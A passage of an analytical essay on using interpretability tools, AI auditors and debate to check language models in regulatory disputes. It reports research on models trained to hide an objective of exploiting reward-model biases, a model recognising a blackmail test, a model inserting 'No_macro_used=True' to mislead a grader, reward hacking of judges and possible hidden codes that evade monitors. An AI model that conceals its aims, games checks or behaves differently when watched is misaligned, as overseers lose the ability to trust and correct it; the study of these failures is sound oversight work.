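The J-space may also reveal aims that a model does not disclose. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model with a hidden objective much like that of the altered Haiku model. Other researchers had trained it to exploit supposed flaws in the programs that score chatbots' answers, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal this aim. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words in the model's J-space even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither appeared for a comparison model without the objective. An auditor could have found this clue without already suspecting what the objective was.

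*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains responses to the research from outside experts invited by Anthropic. One of them, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, found the result about "reward" and "bias" impressive. But he doubts how far it applies to ordinary models, because training an objective into a model can make it represent that subject constantly. He expects the lens to produce many false positives and recommends it more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

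Nanda also questions the conclusion drawn from an intervention. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs of a test that gave it a motive and an opportunity, and words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for such words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. They concluded that its recognition of the test contributed to its good behaviour. Nanda thinks this is probably true to some extent, but points out that removing the directions also makes the model less likely to write the words. A model may behave differently simply because it has not written "this is a test". A control that blocked the words only in the output would help separate the two explanations.

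Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia also tried to replicate the main findings on the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B, computing the lens from just 25 short texts. Swapping concepts changed the model's reports as expected, though weakly, and the experiments with several languages worked. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, which Nanda says may be due to the team's own mistakes or to a less capable model. In questions like the one about the spider, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step, so "France" and "Paris" may simply have similar directions. Gurnee and colleagues had evidence against that explanation in Claude, where swaps of the intermediate step took effect at earlier layers than swaps of the answer.

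Anthropic has released code for the method, according to its research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026). Outsiders can replicate the method on other models, but they cannot download Claude's weights, so only someone to whom Anthropic grants access can check the findings about Claude itself. In a dispute over a particular model, a successful replication on another model, such as Qwen, would show that the method can work, but not that the developer's readout of the disputed model is right.

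### What the words leave out

The experiment on line length should worry anyone who plans to audit a model by reading its J-space, because the model used a fact that never appeared there. Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess loan applications, and the model has learned to mark down one district as automatically as it ends a line. An auditor could examine the J-space for every refusal without seeing the district's name. The test with paired postcodes would still detect the effect, because it works wherever in the model the postcode acts. An activation classifier might find it too, but only if somebody thought to train one for that district.

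Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring the J-space is enough to detect misbehaviour. They suggest that a harmful habit could become automatic if training reinforced it often enough. They also found that most of the sparse autoencoder features outside the J-space concerned grammar and routine bookkeeping. Much of what an auditor would miss by reading only words is therefore probably harmless, but the auditor cannot assume that all of it is.

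Another gap arises because the lens has directions only for single entries in the model's vocabulary. The concept of a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put the two together. Qwen's vocabulary includes Chinese entries that express longer ideas. Nanda and his collaborators often found entries meaning "what does this mean" on sentences whose genre or context was unclear. Weakening the directions for these entries made the model less likely to recognise puns or continue a rhyme. English-language models may represent the same idea without having a single entry for it. The way a developer divides text into pieces therefore partly determines what an auditor can read.

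A list of words also does not show how the concepts relate to one another. When Claude Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results, its J-space contained "fake" and "fraud", apparently because the model had recognised someone else's deception. The same words appeared in a model whose training had led it to cheat on coding tasks, where they seemed to reflect the model's own intent. A regulator who found "fraud" in a chatbot's J-space would have to establish whose fraud the word referred to. She could do so by changing the input, for instance by replacing the suspicious search results with genuine ones and checking whether the word disappeared.

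The J-space consists of what a model is ready to report, and reports can be wrong about causes. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, the neuroscientists whose theory of consciousness inspired the research, treat the ability to put a thought into words as a key sign that a person is conscious of it. But their commentary also notes that people often invent explanations of their own mental processes. They suspect the J-space has a similar limitation, though they say there isn't yet enough evidence. Earlier work by Anthropic researchers found that a language model's account of how it added two numbers bore little relation to the method it had used. A bank's language model could likewise have "debts" in its J-space, ready to give as its reason, when its decision depended mostly on something else. Swapping or removing "debts" to see whether the decision changes would test that reason better than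 reading the J-space alone.

A developer may also be able to change what the reviewer reads. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write about its ethical principles when someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. Afterwards, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" appeared in its J-space even when nobody interrupted. On a test of whether it would admit to fabricating a software bug, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 is completely dishonest. Removing the directions for 176 such words raised the score to 0.22, so the words were connected to a real improvement. But a developer who knew that a regulator would read the J-space would have a motive to produce the words without the improvement. Because the experiment does not show whether that is possible, a regulator should also test the model's conduct.

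Because of these limits, a readout is more useful for finding evidence of a hidden objective than for ruling one out. If an auditor finds nothing suspicious, the model may have no hidden objective, or it may have one that is automatic, spread over several words, or outside the vocabulary.

### Could people understand the rest?

One response is to keep studying these representations, on the assumption that people could understand them even though they are not in words. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, state this assumption as a conjecture. Their *Principle of Explanatory Optimism* holds that humans can understand the algorithms that neural networks learn when they generalise, meaning when they succeed on cases outside their training data. They argue that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network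 by its internal causes, can succeed only if the principle is true.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue, in part, that a network that generalises must contain something to explain. Training data inherit regularities from the world, and unlike a network that has only memorised random data, one that handles new cases has captured some of them. An explanation can therefore describe that network more briefly than a list of all its numbers would. But a brief description need not be understandable. As they acknowledge, compressing a computer file does not generally make it easier to understand.

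Their definition of faithfulness does not require a human reader either. An explanation is faithful to the extent that the activations it predicts at each layer match the model's real ones, and matching the model's answers is not enough. A program could make this comparison, so an explanation could pass even if no person could follow it. Under the contestability view, this comparison would provide something to check, while the readability requirement also needs the Principle of Explanatory Optimism.

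The evidence for the principle is limited. Gross and colleagues worked out how a small network picks the largest of four numbers, but that task was easy to understand from the start. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that networks often rely on concepts that are not obvious to humans. A companion paper by Ayonrinde proposes teaching people these *machine concepts*. The Chinese entries in Qwen illustrate what this might involve. English has no common word for "text whose genre is still unclear", but a person could learn the concept from examples and then be tested on predicting which new sentences activate it. In adversarial review, the developer should not be the only teacher, because he could choose examples that make a pattern for concealment look like one for politeness.

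Even if the principle is true, it may not help a refused loan applicant much. Humans can understand quantum mechanics, but most have not studied it. If an expert needs a year to learn the concepts behind one model, the principle supports a readability requirement only if the reader can be a human expert and the model stays in use that long.

If the principle is false, nobody will ever understand some of what determines a model's behaviour, however good the tools become. A strict defender of the readability requirement would then have to say that nobody can hold a developer to account for that part of the model's behaviour, and might want to keep such models out of important decisions. A defender of the contestability view could still use classifiers with known error rates, interventions and tests with paired inputs, but these methods would not show in advance where they were likely to fail.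 A classifier's error rates describe the cases that people have tried. Without understanding the pattern it detects, the two sides would have little basis for predicting how it will do on a new kind of lie or after the developer retrains the model, so they would have to keep testing it.

As with formal proofs, people would still have to decide what to test for. Someone who knows the facts can judge that an output was deceptive even if she can't interpret the activations behind it, and her judgments can serve as labels for training a classifier. But people couldn't label examples of a harm that no human can recognise.

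## Translating internal representations into language

The Jacobian lens can give an auditor the word "fraud" without showing whose fraud it refers to. A natural language autoencoder, the tool that helped auditors discover the altered Haiku model's hidden motivation, turns an activation into several sentences, which can specify who is deceiving whom but can also be false.

### From numbers to text and back

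The method uses two language models, both made from copies of the model under examination. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the first the activation verbaliser. They prompt it to describe an activation, which they insert at one position in the prompt, where the numbers for an ordinary word would go. The verbaliser then writes four or five snippets of text.

The second model, the activation reconstructor, receives only this text and tries to produce the original activation. It has the same layers as the examined model, up to the one that the activation came from. If h is the activation, z the text and R(z) the reconstructor's estimate, training tries to reduce the error L:

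L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

To calculate ‖h − R(z)‖², one subtracts the two lists number by number, squares the differences and adds them up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as a share of the variation among activations, where h̄ is the average activation:

variance explained = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Suppose there are only two activations, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). Their average is (0.6, 0), and always guessing the average gives a squared error of 0.64 for each. If the reconstructor's estimates are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.6, −0.4), its squared error is 0.16 for each, and the variance explained is 1 − 0.16/0.64 = 0.75. A perfect reconstructor would score 1, and guessing the average scores 0.

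Training improves the two models together. It moves the reconstructor's estimates closer to the real activations, and it makes the verbaliser more likely to write the kinds of text that led to good estimates. The verbaliser learns by trial and error because nobody knows what the activations mean, so there are no correct descriptions to train it on.

This objective doesn't require the text to be readable by people. The verbaliser would earn the same reward for gibberish if the reconstructor could decode it, and in some early experiments the text became garbled while the variance explained kept rising. Readability comes from a stage before the main training, in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.5 passages that broke off at random points and asked it what a language model must be "thinking about" there to predict the next words. The verbaliser learned to produce Claude's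 answers from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse. This stage brought the variance explained to 0.3–0.4. The main training then penalised the verbaliser for drifting from the style it had learned. The finished tools for three Claude models reached 0.6–0.8.

The verbaliser therefore begins by imitating one language model's guesses about another. The main training can correct those guesses only where doing so improves the reconstructor's output.

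### What the translations get right and wrong

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, translations of its internal representations showed the model treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before it began answering in Russian. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. The translations had suggested where to look for evidence that anyone with access to the data could read.

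Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether a translation describes something that influences the model. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the translation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the translation, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two resulting estimates to the model's activation made the model end the next line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Some of the other lines made little sense.

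The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the edit may just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt indicated that even numbers would be rewarded, and the model usually gave an even number although the user had asked for an odd one. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the translation and steered the model with the difference between the two versions, it gave odd numbers more often. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the set-up, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

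Confabulations like the king who did not appear in the passage were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat throughout training, while the quality of the writing fell. Claims about themes were true more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring positions were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim generally damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to determine whether a particular claim was true.

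Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims with a short final phase of training. A language model checked each translation against the text, rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. When they used this method throughout training, the translations became vague. Mossing also worked on the original autoencoder method, so the study is not fully independent. The extra training can correct only claims that somebody could have checked against the text anyway. Removing obvious mistakes may also make a translation's claims about the model's motives more convincing to a reviewer without making them more accurate.

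### How a false description can earn a good score

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training rewards text for identifying an activation, whether or not the text explains it correctly. In their example, a translation states that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the list of words, in which case the claim about softening bad news could be false without lowering the score. They compare the translation to a witness who describes a suspect well enough for the police to pick him out of a line-up, but does not know what the suspect did.

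*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and Turner that supports this argument. They first trained one verbaliser on plausible summaries and another on deliberately implausible ones. After the main training, the variance explained was almost the same, at 0.70 and 0.68. A language model judged 7.6 percent of the first verbaliser's claims plausible, and 0.7 percent of the second's. The first had started at 21 percent, so the main training had made its claims less plausible. Both verbalisers were for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and the rates for Claude may be very different. But the experiment shows that a high variance explained is little evidence that the translations are true.

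Denamganaï also tested a released tool for the same small model. He used the reconstructor as a stand-in for a human reviewer, which should favour the tool because the reconstructor's estimates can be compared directly with the real activation. The reconstructor identified the right translation in all 320 comparisons between a conversation's own translation and one from another conversation. Denamganaï then had another model alter a single claim in each translation, such as changing "trademark" to "copyright". The reconstructor identified the original over the altered version only 60.2 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With 35 conversations, even that small advantage could be due to chance.

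However, Denamganaï's test counts the original translation as true. If the original claim was a confabulation, the test compared two false claims, with no reason to expect either to be preferred. Such pairs would pull the result towards 50 percent, so it may somewhat understate how well the reconstructor recognises truth.

### Looking for a private code

The verbaliser and the reconstructor train together, so they could develop a code that a human reader would not notice. For example, the verbaliser might write "notably" whenever an activation concerns money, and the text would still look like ordinary English.

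One test is to change the text's wording but keep its meaning, then see whether the reconstructor can still use it. If a word choice such as "notably" carried the information, a paraphrase or a French translation should destroy it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried both, and shuffled the order of the snippets. Each change reduced the variance explained only slightly, and the reduction did not grow during training. Summarising the text in two or three sentences reduced it much more, but a summary also removes ordinary information.

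Denamganaï got a similar result. The median paraphrase moved the reconstructed activation by only 2.1 percent of the distance to the reconstruction for a different conversation, while shuffling the words moved it by about 15 percent. But one paraphrase in 20 moved it by more than 25 percent, and Denamganaï could not tell from the text which ones would. The model that wrote the paraphrases was also a close relative of the verbaliser, so it may have kept patterns of wording that an unrelated writer would have changed.

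These tests can find a code in the wording but not in the content. Suppose the verbaliser invents a king whenever a passage concerns taxes, and the reconstructor has learned to interpret the king accordingly. Translating the text into French would preserve the king, and so the code. Such a code might help explain why false claims persist, because a false claim related to the passage can still help the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting related false claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones. A reviewer could look for such a code by replacing the king with another invented detail that fits the passage equally well and measuring how much the reconstruction changes.

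### Reading the model or reading the text

A reviewer may learn nothing about the model from a translation, even a true one. An activation contains much information about the preceding text, and the verbaliser is a capable language model, so it might recover the gist of that text and comment on it, as any reader could. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that this possibility, known as text inversion, makes such tools hard to evaluate.

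*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that, on one group of standard tests, a model given only the text did at least as well as tools that read activations. Denamganaï concludes more generally that a translation can help a reviewer who already has the transcript only with questions that the transcript does not answer.

Researchers can pose such a question by training a model to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, subtracted the original model's activations from those of its secret-keeping version and translated the difference. They recovered the word for most of the models. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), verbalisers made for the original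 models named the secret word at 14 to 27 percent of positions in twelve secret-keeping versions. A clever reader might sometimes guess the word from the hints, but these results are still better evidence than an accurate summary would be that a translation can reveal more than the text does.

Bazzani and Mossing asked the small model Qwen3-8B to infer a writer's native language, a blogger's age and the period of a book. With almost every wording of the question, it did better when given translations of its own activations than when given the text. The activations therefore contained information that the model did not use when it answered from the text. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so a reviewer with access to a stronger model might not have needed the translations.

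Their results were less encouraging for questions about what would have changed an answer. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with a mark beside the correct option, followed by one with the mark beside a wrong option. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark and asked again to see if the mark was the cause. They then gave another model only a translation and asked it whether the mark had caused the mistake. Its accuracy stopped improving after the first fifth of the verbaliser's training, and none of their changes to the method clearly helped. They also cite Adam Karvonen and others, who found that several ways of reading activations, including this one, were no better than the transcript for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

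If a loan applicant wants to know whether she would have been approved with a different postcode, she would learn more from having her file resubmitted with that postcode than from a translation of the model's internal representations.

### When a model recognises a test

A transcript may also fail to show evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Developers cite test results as evidence that a model behaves well, but this evidence is weaker if the model can recognise tests and behaves differently during them. In the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer was going to have it replaced and that he was having an affair. It did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but one translation included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

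Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such signs in 16 evaluations. From each transcript they took 50 random positions in the model's responses, translated the activations, and had another language model grade the translations. If any of the 50 translations referred to a test, they counted the transcript as showing awareness. By this measure, more than 5 percent of transcripts showed awareness in 10 of the 16 evaluations. In seven of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its written output. For comparison, the researchers examined 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using the model for coding. Two of them, or 4 percent, counted as showing awareness, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

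The researchers then tried to raise and lower the model's awareness. They found a direction in its activations by comparing a prompt about being tested with a similar prompt that did not mention testing. In six evaluations, adding this direction raised the measured awareness and subtracting it lowered it. They also rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, they turned an exam question about an unknown compound into a message from a chemist who had just made it. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

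These results support the claim that the measure tracks something real, but the percentages are easy to misread. The measure flagged only two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 14 percent, and an evaluation only slightly above 5 percent may not differ from ordinary use. Small grading errors also add up, because a transcript counts as aware if the grader flags even one of its 50 translations. If the grader's errors were independent, wrongly flagging one translation in 1,000 would misclassify about 5 percent of transcripts as aware, and wrongly flagging one in 100 would misclassify about 40 percent. The measure can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it found less than the model openly expressed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the figures only for comparisons.

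Šekrst and Geld raise a different objection. The experiments show that something in the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but it might be a reaction to exam formatting or artificial wording. Such a reaction would rise and fall just as a belief about being tested would.

If translations of a model's internal representations suggest that it recognises when it is being tested, a regulator can ask the developer to repeat the tests with more realistic prompts. If the model then behaves worse, the regulator has a finding about its conduct and may not need to determine whether the cause was a belief or a reaction to formatting. If it behaves equally well, the developer's original results become more credible.

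### Asking questions about an activation

A verbaliser writes whatever helps the reconstructor, which may not be what a reviewer wants to know. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) train a model to answer questions instead. They insert activations into its prompt and follow them with a question in plain English, such as whether the text expresses a positive sentiment. The training questions have known answers. Some are about the examined model's instructions, some are yes-or-no questions about a text, and others ask for the words just before or after the activation.

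The resulting *activation oracle* can sometimes answer questions unlike those it was trained on. In tests on 20 models with a secret word, an oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method for looking inside the models. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each task, chose the better one using separate examples, and reported its result. This is a reasonable way to measure what an oracle can do, but in a dispute nobody would know which wording to trust.

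Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question moved the oracles' scores by about 10 percent in either direction. One question was "Why did the assistant answer with this?", while another, more leading question asked whether it had answered that way "out of ethical concern". The oracles also made up confident answers. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one gave an explanation about memorable brand names. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think their simple training method made both problems worse, but they find an oracle's made-up answers harder to interpret than a verbaliser's, because an oracle can draw on the question itself.

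Lawyers can cross-examine an oracle, which they cannot do with an ordinary program, but the answers come from the oracle and not from the model under review. An auditor who asks whether a bank's model is penalising an applicant's district should also ask the oracle the same question about activations from files that contain no address. If the oracle often answers yes for those files too, its yes about the applicant is weak evidence. The two sides could also agree on the wording of the question beforehand and include a version that suggests the opposite answer.

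### Using a translation in a dispute

Anthropic announced the autoencoder with the phrase "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". Šekrst and Geld fear that a regulator who takes this description literally will treat a translation as testimony, and the lack of an incriminating translation as proof of innocence. The experiments with secret words illustrate the second mistake. The translations left the word out at 73 to 86 percent of positions, so an auditor who examined only one position would probably have missed it.

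Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an incident from Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos Preview. The model had instructions to complete a task without macros, a kind of shortcut in code, but it used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" in its script. Translations of the model's internal representations described this line as a trick to mislead whoever graded the work, although the model had written nothing about a grader.

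Suppose a regulator accuses the developer of training a deceptive model, and the developer replies that the line was a careless mistake. Anyone can tell from the script that the line was false, but the claim about the model's motive depends on the translation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating such a claim as a hypothesis and testing it with other methods. Šekrst and Geld object that the most important claims can't be tested independently, because nobody can look up the true motive of a model in use.

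Their objection is right about final proof, but we can still test predictions based on a claim about a motive. If the model wrote the line to mislead a grader, it should do so less often when the task makes clear that nobody will grade the script. Šekrst and Geld also suggest a test based on the rhyme experiment. The regulator could delete the mention of the grader from the translation and run both versions through the reconstructor. If the two estimates hardly differ, the good reconstruction doesn't support the claim. If they do differ, she can steer the model with the difference between them and see whether it stops writing the line.

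Until such a test is done, the translation is weak evidence. Its weight depends on how often the verbaliser makes the same claim about models without the motive. The regulator could estimate this by trying the verbaliser on models with and without a motive planted by researchers, but a planted motive may be easier to detect than one that arose by accident.

The best test depends on the kind of claim. Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess loan applications, and an auditor translates its activations just before a refusal:

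| Claim in the translation | How to check it | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The file mentions a career break | Read the file | Whether the model used this fact |
| The model represents the applicant as foreign | Apply an activation classifier or a separately trained verbaliser | Whether this affects the decision |
| The model is refusing her because of her district | Resubmit the file with another district | Why the district matters |
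| The model is hiding its real reason | Compare its conduct when it does and does not have cause to expect a check | Whether "hiding" is the best description |

The applicant could do only the first check herself. Šekrst and Geld propose that a translation should separate the parts that identify an activation from those that explain its role, and mark the explanations as hypotheses until someone has tested them. These labels would especially help someone like her, who may trust the fluent claim about her district more than she should.

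A reviewer who receives only the text also has to trust the developer's selection. The verbaliser samples its words partly at random, so the same activation produces a different translation each time. If an incriminating theme appears in 60 percent of translations, a developer who generates five has a 92 percent chance of getting at least one without it. The developer can also choose which position and layer to translate. For some models with a secret word, Bazzani and Mossing found that activations from an earlier layer revealed the word more reliably than activations from the layer they had trained the verbaliser on. The length of training also matters, since performance on one of their auditing tasks, identifying when a book was written, improved at first and then declined.

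The reviewer should therefore have the activation, the verbaliser and the reconstructor. She can then generate many translations and count how often a theme recurs. She can also run the developer's translation through the reconstructor. If Denamganaï's results hold for larger models, this check would expose a translation that belonged to another conversation, but it would often miss a single altered word, such as "deliberately" changed to "accidentally", which might be all that a dishonest developer needed.

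To confirm that the activation came from the disputed conversation, the reviewer needs the transcript and the model's weights so that she can compute it again. The weights would also let her steer the model and train a second verbaliser from summaries written by a different model. A claim that appeared in both verbalisers' translations would be less likely to come from the first one's starting point. A developer that fears theft could keep the weights on its own computers and let the reviewer run these tests there.

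Cost limits how thoroughly a reviewer can check a model. For Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open model, the main stage of training the translator took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. A regulator could afford that, but the largest models would need far more. Each translation is up to about 500 tokens long, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to translate every position in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. To reduce the cost, Bazzani and Mossing averaged the activations of neighbouring positions and translated the average. This made it easier to detect information that a model had fabricated over a whole passage, as long as the averaged stretch was no longer than the passage. But it made a secret word harder to find, because the word showed up mainly at the start of the model's reply. A reviewer who can translate only part of a transcript should choose that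 part herself and include some random positions, so that the developer cannot predict where she will look.

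## When the reviewer is itself an AI system

Translating the activations at every position in a 10,000-token transcript could produce five million tokens of text. A regulator won't read that much about one conversation, but she could have another AI system read it for her. An AI system can also work with evidence that people cannot read, such as the activations themselves. If the system reports that a chatbot has a hidden objective, the regulator has to decide whether that report is a good enough reason to act against the developer.

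### An AI auditor and a planted objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI system audit the altered Haiku model. The researchers who altered it had first trained it on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly common to all reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. The biases included the preference for chocolate in recipes and an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to conceal that it was doing so.

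Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no knowledge of the paper that introduced the altered model. The auditor questioned the model, examined its internals, tested hypotheses and submitted a report on the root cause of the odd behaviour. Depending on which tools the researchers provided, it might also have translations of activations, features from a sparse autoencoder, or a way to search the model's training data. They trained the translator and the sparse autoencoder only on general text, without the invented documents.

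Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, graded the reports. A report passed only if it showed that the altered model knew it was exploiting documented biases of reward models, so a list of strange habits was not enough. Two of the researchers had graded 22 reports themselves and adjusted Opus's instructions until its grades matched theirs.

According to Anthropic, auditors without the training data succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time when they had translations, and less than 3 percent of the time when they didn't. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to show one of its habits, such as putting chocolate in a recipe, and found translations that attributed the habit to "known reward model biases". Sparse features did not reliably help, whether or not the auditor could search the training data. In their reports, the auditors cited a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea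 that linked the habits.

These success rates are low, but a regulator can run an AI auditor many times. If each run has a 13 percent chance of success, 20 runs have a 94 percent chance of at least one success. About 17 of the 20 reports would still be wrong or incomplete, and the regulator would have to test their claims to find a correct one. The chances could be much worse with a model whose problem nobody had planted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues knew from earlier research which layer to examine, and the output of translators for a later layer mentioned particular habits but not the reward models behind them.

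The auditor did better when it could search only the data from the first stage of training, which included the invented documents, than when it could search all the data. With all the data, it apparently assumed that the cause lay in the later stages and mostly searched there.

The experiment shows that an AI system can do much of an auditor's work. But the successful auditors read English translations, which a person with enough time could also have read to check the conclusion, so the experiment does not establish that unreadable explanations are enough. Readable text may even help a machine reviewer, since language models learn mostly from text, but comparing the translator with the sparse autoencoder can't establish this because they differ in too many other ways.

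### Two advocates and a weaker judge

A regulator who cannot follow the evidence could have two AI systems argue about it. Irving and colleagues proposed this method, called debate, in 2018 for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Two equally capable systems defend opposing answers and point out flaws in each other's arguments. A person or a weaker model then decides which answer is right. The method relies on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

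Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for an answer and the judge can question it. A refused loan applicant is in much the same position as this judge, because only the bank explains the refusal. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Many of the human judges' mistakes happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

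*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about ten little-known developments in science and technology. The judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after the debate. The researchers arranged for about half of the human judges to start with a false belief about the general topic.

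| Judge | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate clearly improved people's answers, but they may still have done no better than guessing, which would be right half the time. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, and with that many, their true accuracy after a debate could plausibly be between about 47 and 68 percent. The models started with much better answers, so they had less room to improve. That does not explain why debate made Gemma worse. Sonnet 4 also declined, but that could be due to chance.

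*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible reason for such mixed results. A strong model answered programming and logic problems, and the same model acted as a critic that could agree or disagree with the answer. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. In three of five pairings of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Most of the gain came from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers.

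The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its claims. In the other two pairings, the judge tended to accept the critic's objections without checking them. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. If the rule holds, a regulator needs a critic more capable than her own AI reviewer, and the best candidate may belong to the developer under review.

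A judge can also become less reliable once other systems are trained to persuade it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems by rewarding answers that a weaker judge model accepted. The judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, because the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. It also raised the model's peak accuracy from 72.6 to 74.7 percent, closing 45 percent of the gap to the 77.3 percent the model reached when rewarded directly for correct answers.

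The critic's length also had to be limited. In early experiments its criticisms grew longer and longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but Kenton and colleagues note that the limits also keep the critic from making a detailed case. A developer that could practise against a regulator's AI judge might find similar weaknesses, so the regulator should not give developers unlimited access to the judge before a dispute.

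### Solutions written for a checker

Prover-verifier games train a model to write solutions that a weaker model can check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) adapted the idea to language models. The prover receives a problem x and writes a solution z. The verifier then gives a number v(x, z) between 0 and 1, its estimate of how likely the answer is to be correct. The prover's solutions are *checkable* by this verifier if both of these conditions hold:

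1. The prover always writes correct solutions that convince the verifier.
2. No "sneaky" prover from the same family of models can convince the verifier of an incorrect solution.

During training, the prover sometimes has the honest role and sometimes the sneaky one, and the verifier learns to tell good solutions from bad.

Neither condition refers to a person. Suppose a model calculates how much benefit a claimant is owed after 5,000 small payments and deductions. It could write out the running total after each one in a fixed format. A verifier could compare each total with the one before and catch any error, but a person would lose track within a page. The model could instead write that most of the payments and deductions cancel out and only the last three matter. A person could easily follow this, but the verifier might have no way to confirm it. A trained verifier may also rely on patterns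 that people would not notice. As with natural language autoencoders, the game itself does not reward writing that people can follow. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* acknowledges that checkability may not capture everything we want from legibility.

Training one model to be both correct and checkable can make it less accurate, a loss known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) divides the work between a solver, trained only to be correct, and a translator, which rewrites the solver's solution in a form the verifier can check. The paper reports stable training without the tax. It also proves that the game is in equilibrium, meaning no player can do better by changing strategy, exactly when the translator is faithful and its output is checkable.

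The translator is faithful to the solution it receives, but that solution may not describe how the solver reached it. A faithful translation may be enough for the benefit claimant, who mainly wants to know whether the amount is right. An auditor who suspects a hidden objective wants to know why the model acted as it did, and she can't learn that from a correct solution alone.

A trained verifier is also less dependable than a formal proof checker. The definition of checkability covers only sneaky provers from one family of models. If a developer has a more capable model, that model's false solutions may convince a verifier that caught every false solution in training.

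### Who checks the checker

Whether a machine audits, judges a debate or checks a solution, it can be wrong. This leads to an argument that a person must stand at the end of the chain:

1. A machine reviewer's verdict deserves weight only if the reviewer is reliable.
2. Somebody has to establish that it is reliable.
3. If another machine does this, the same question arises about that machine.
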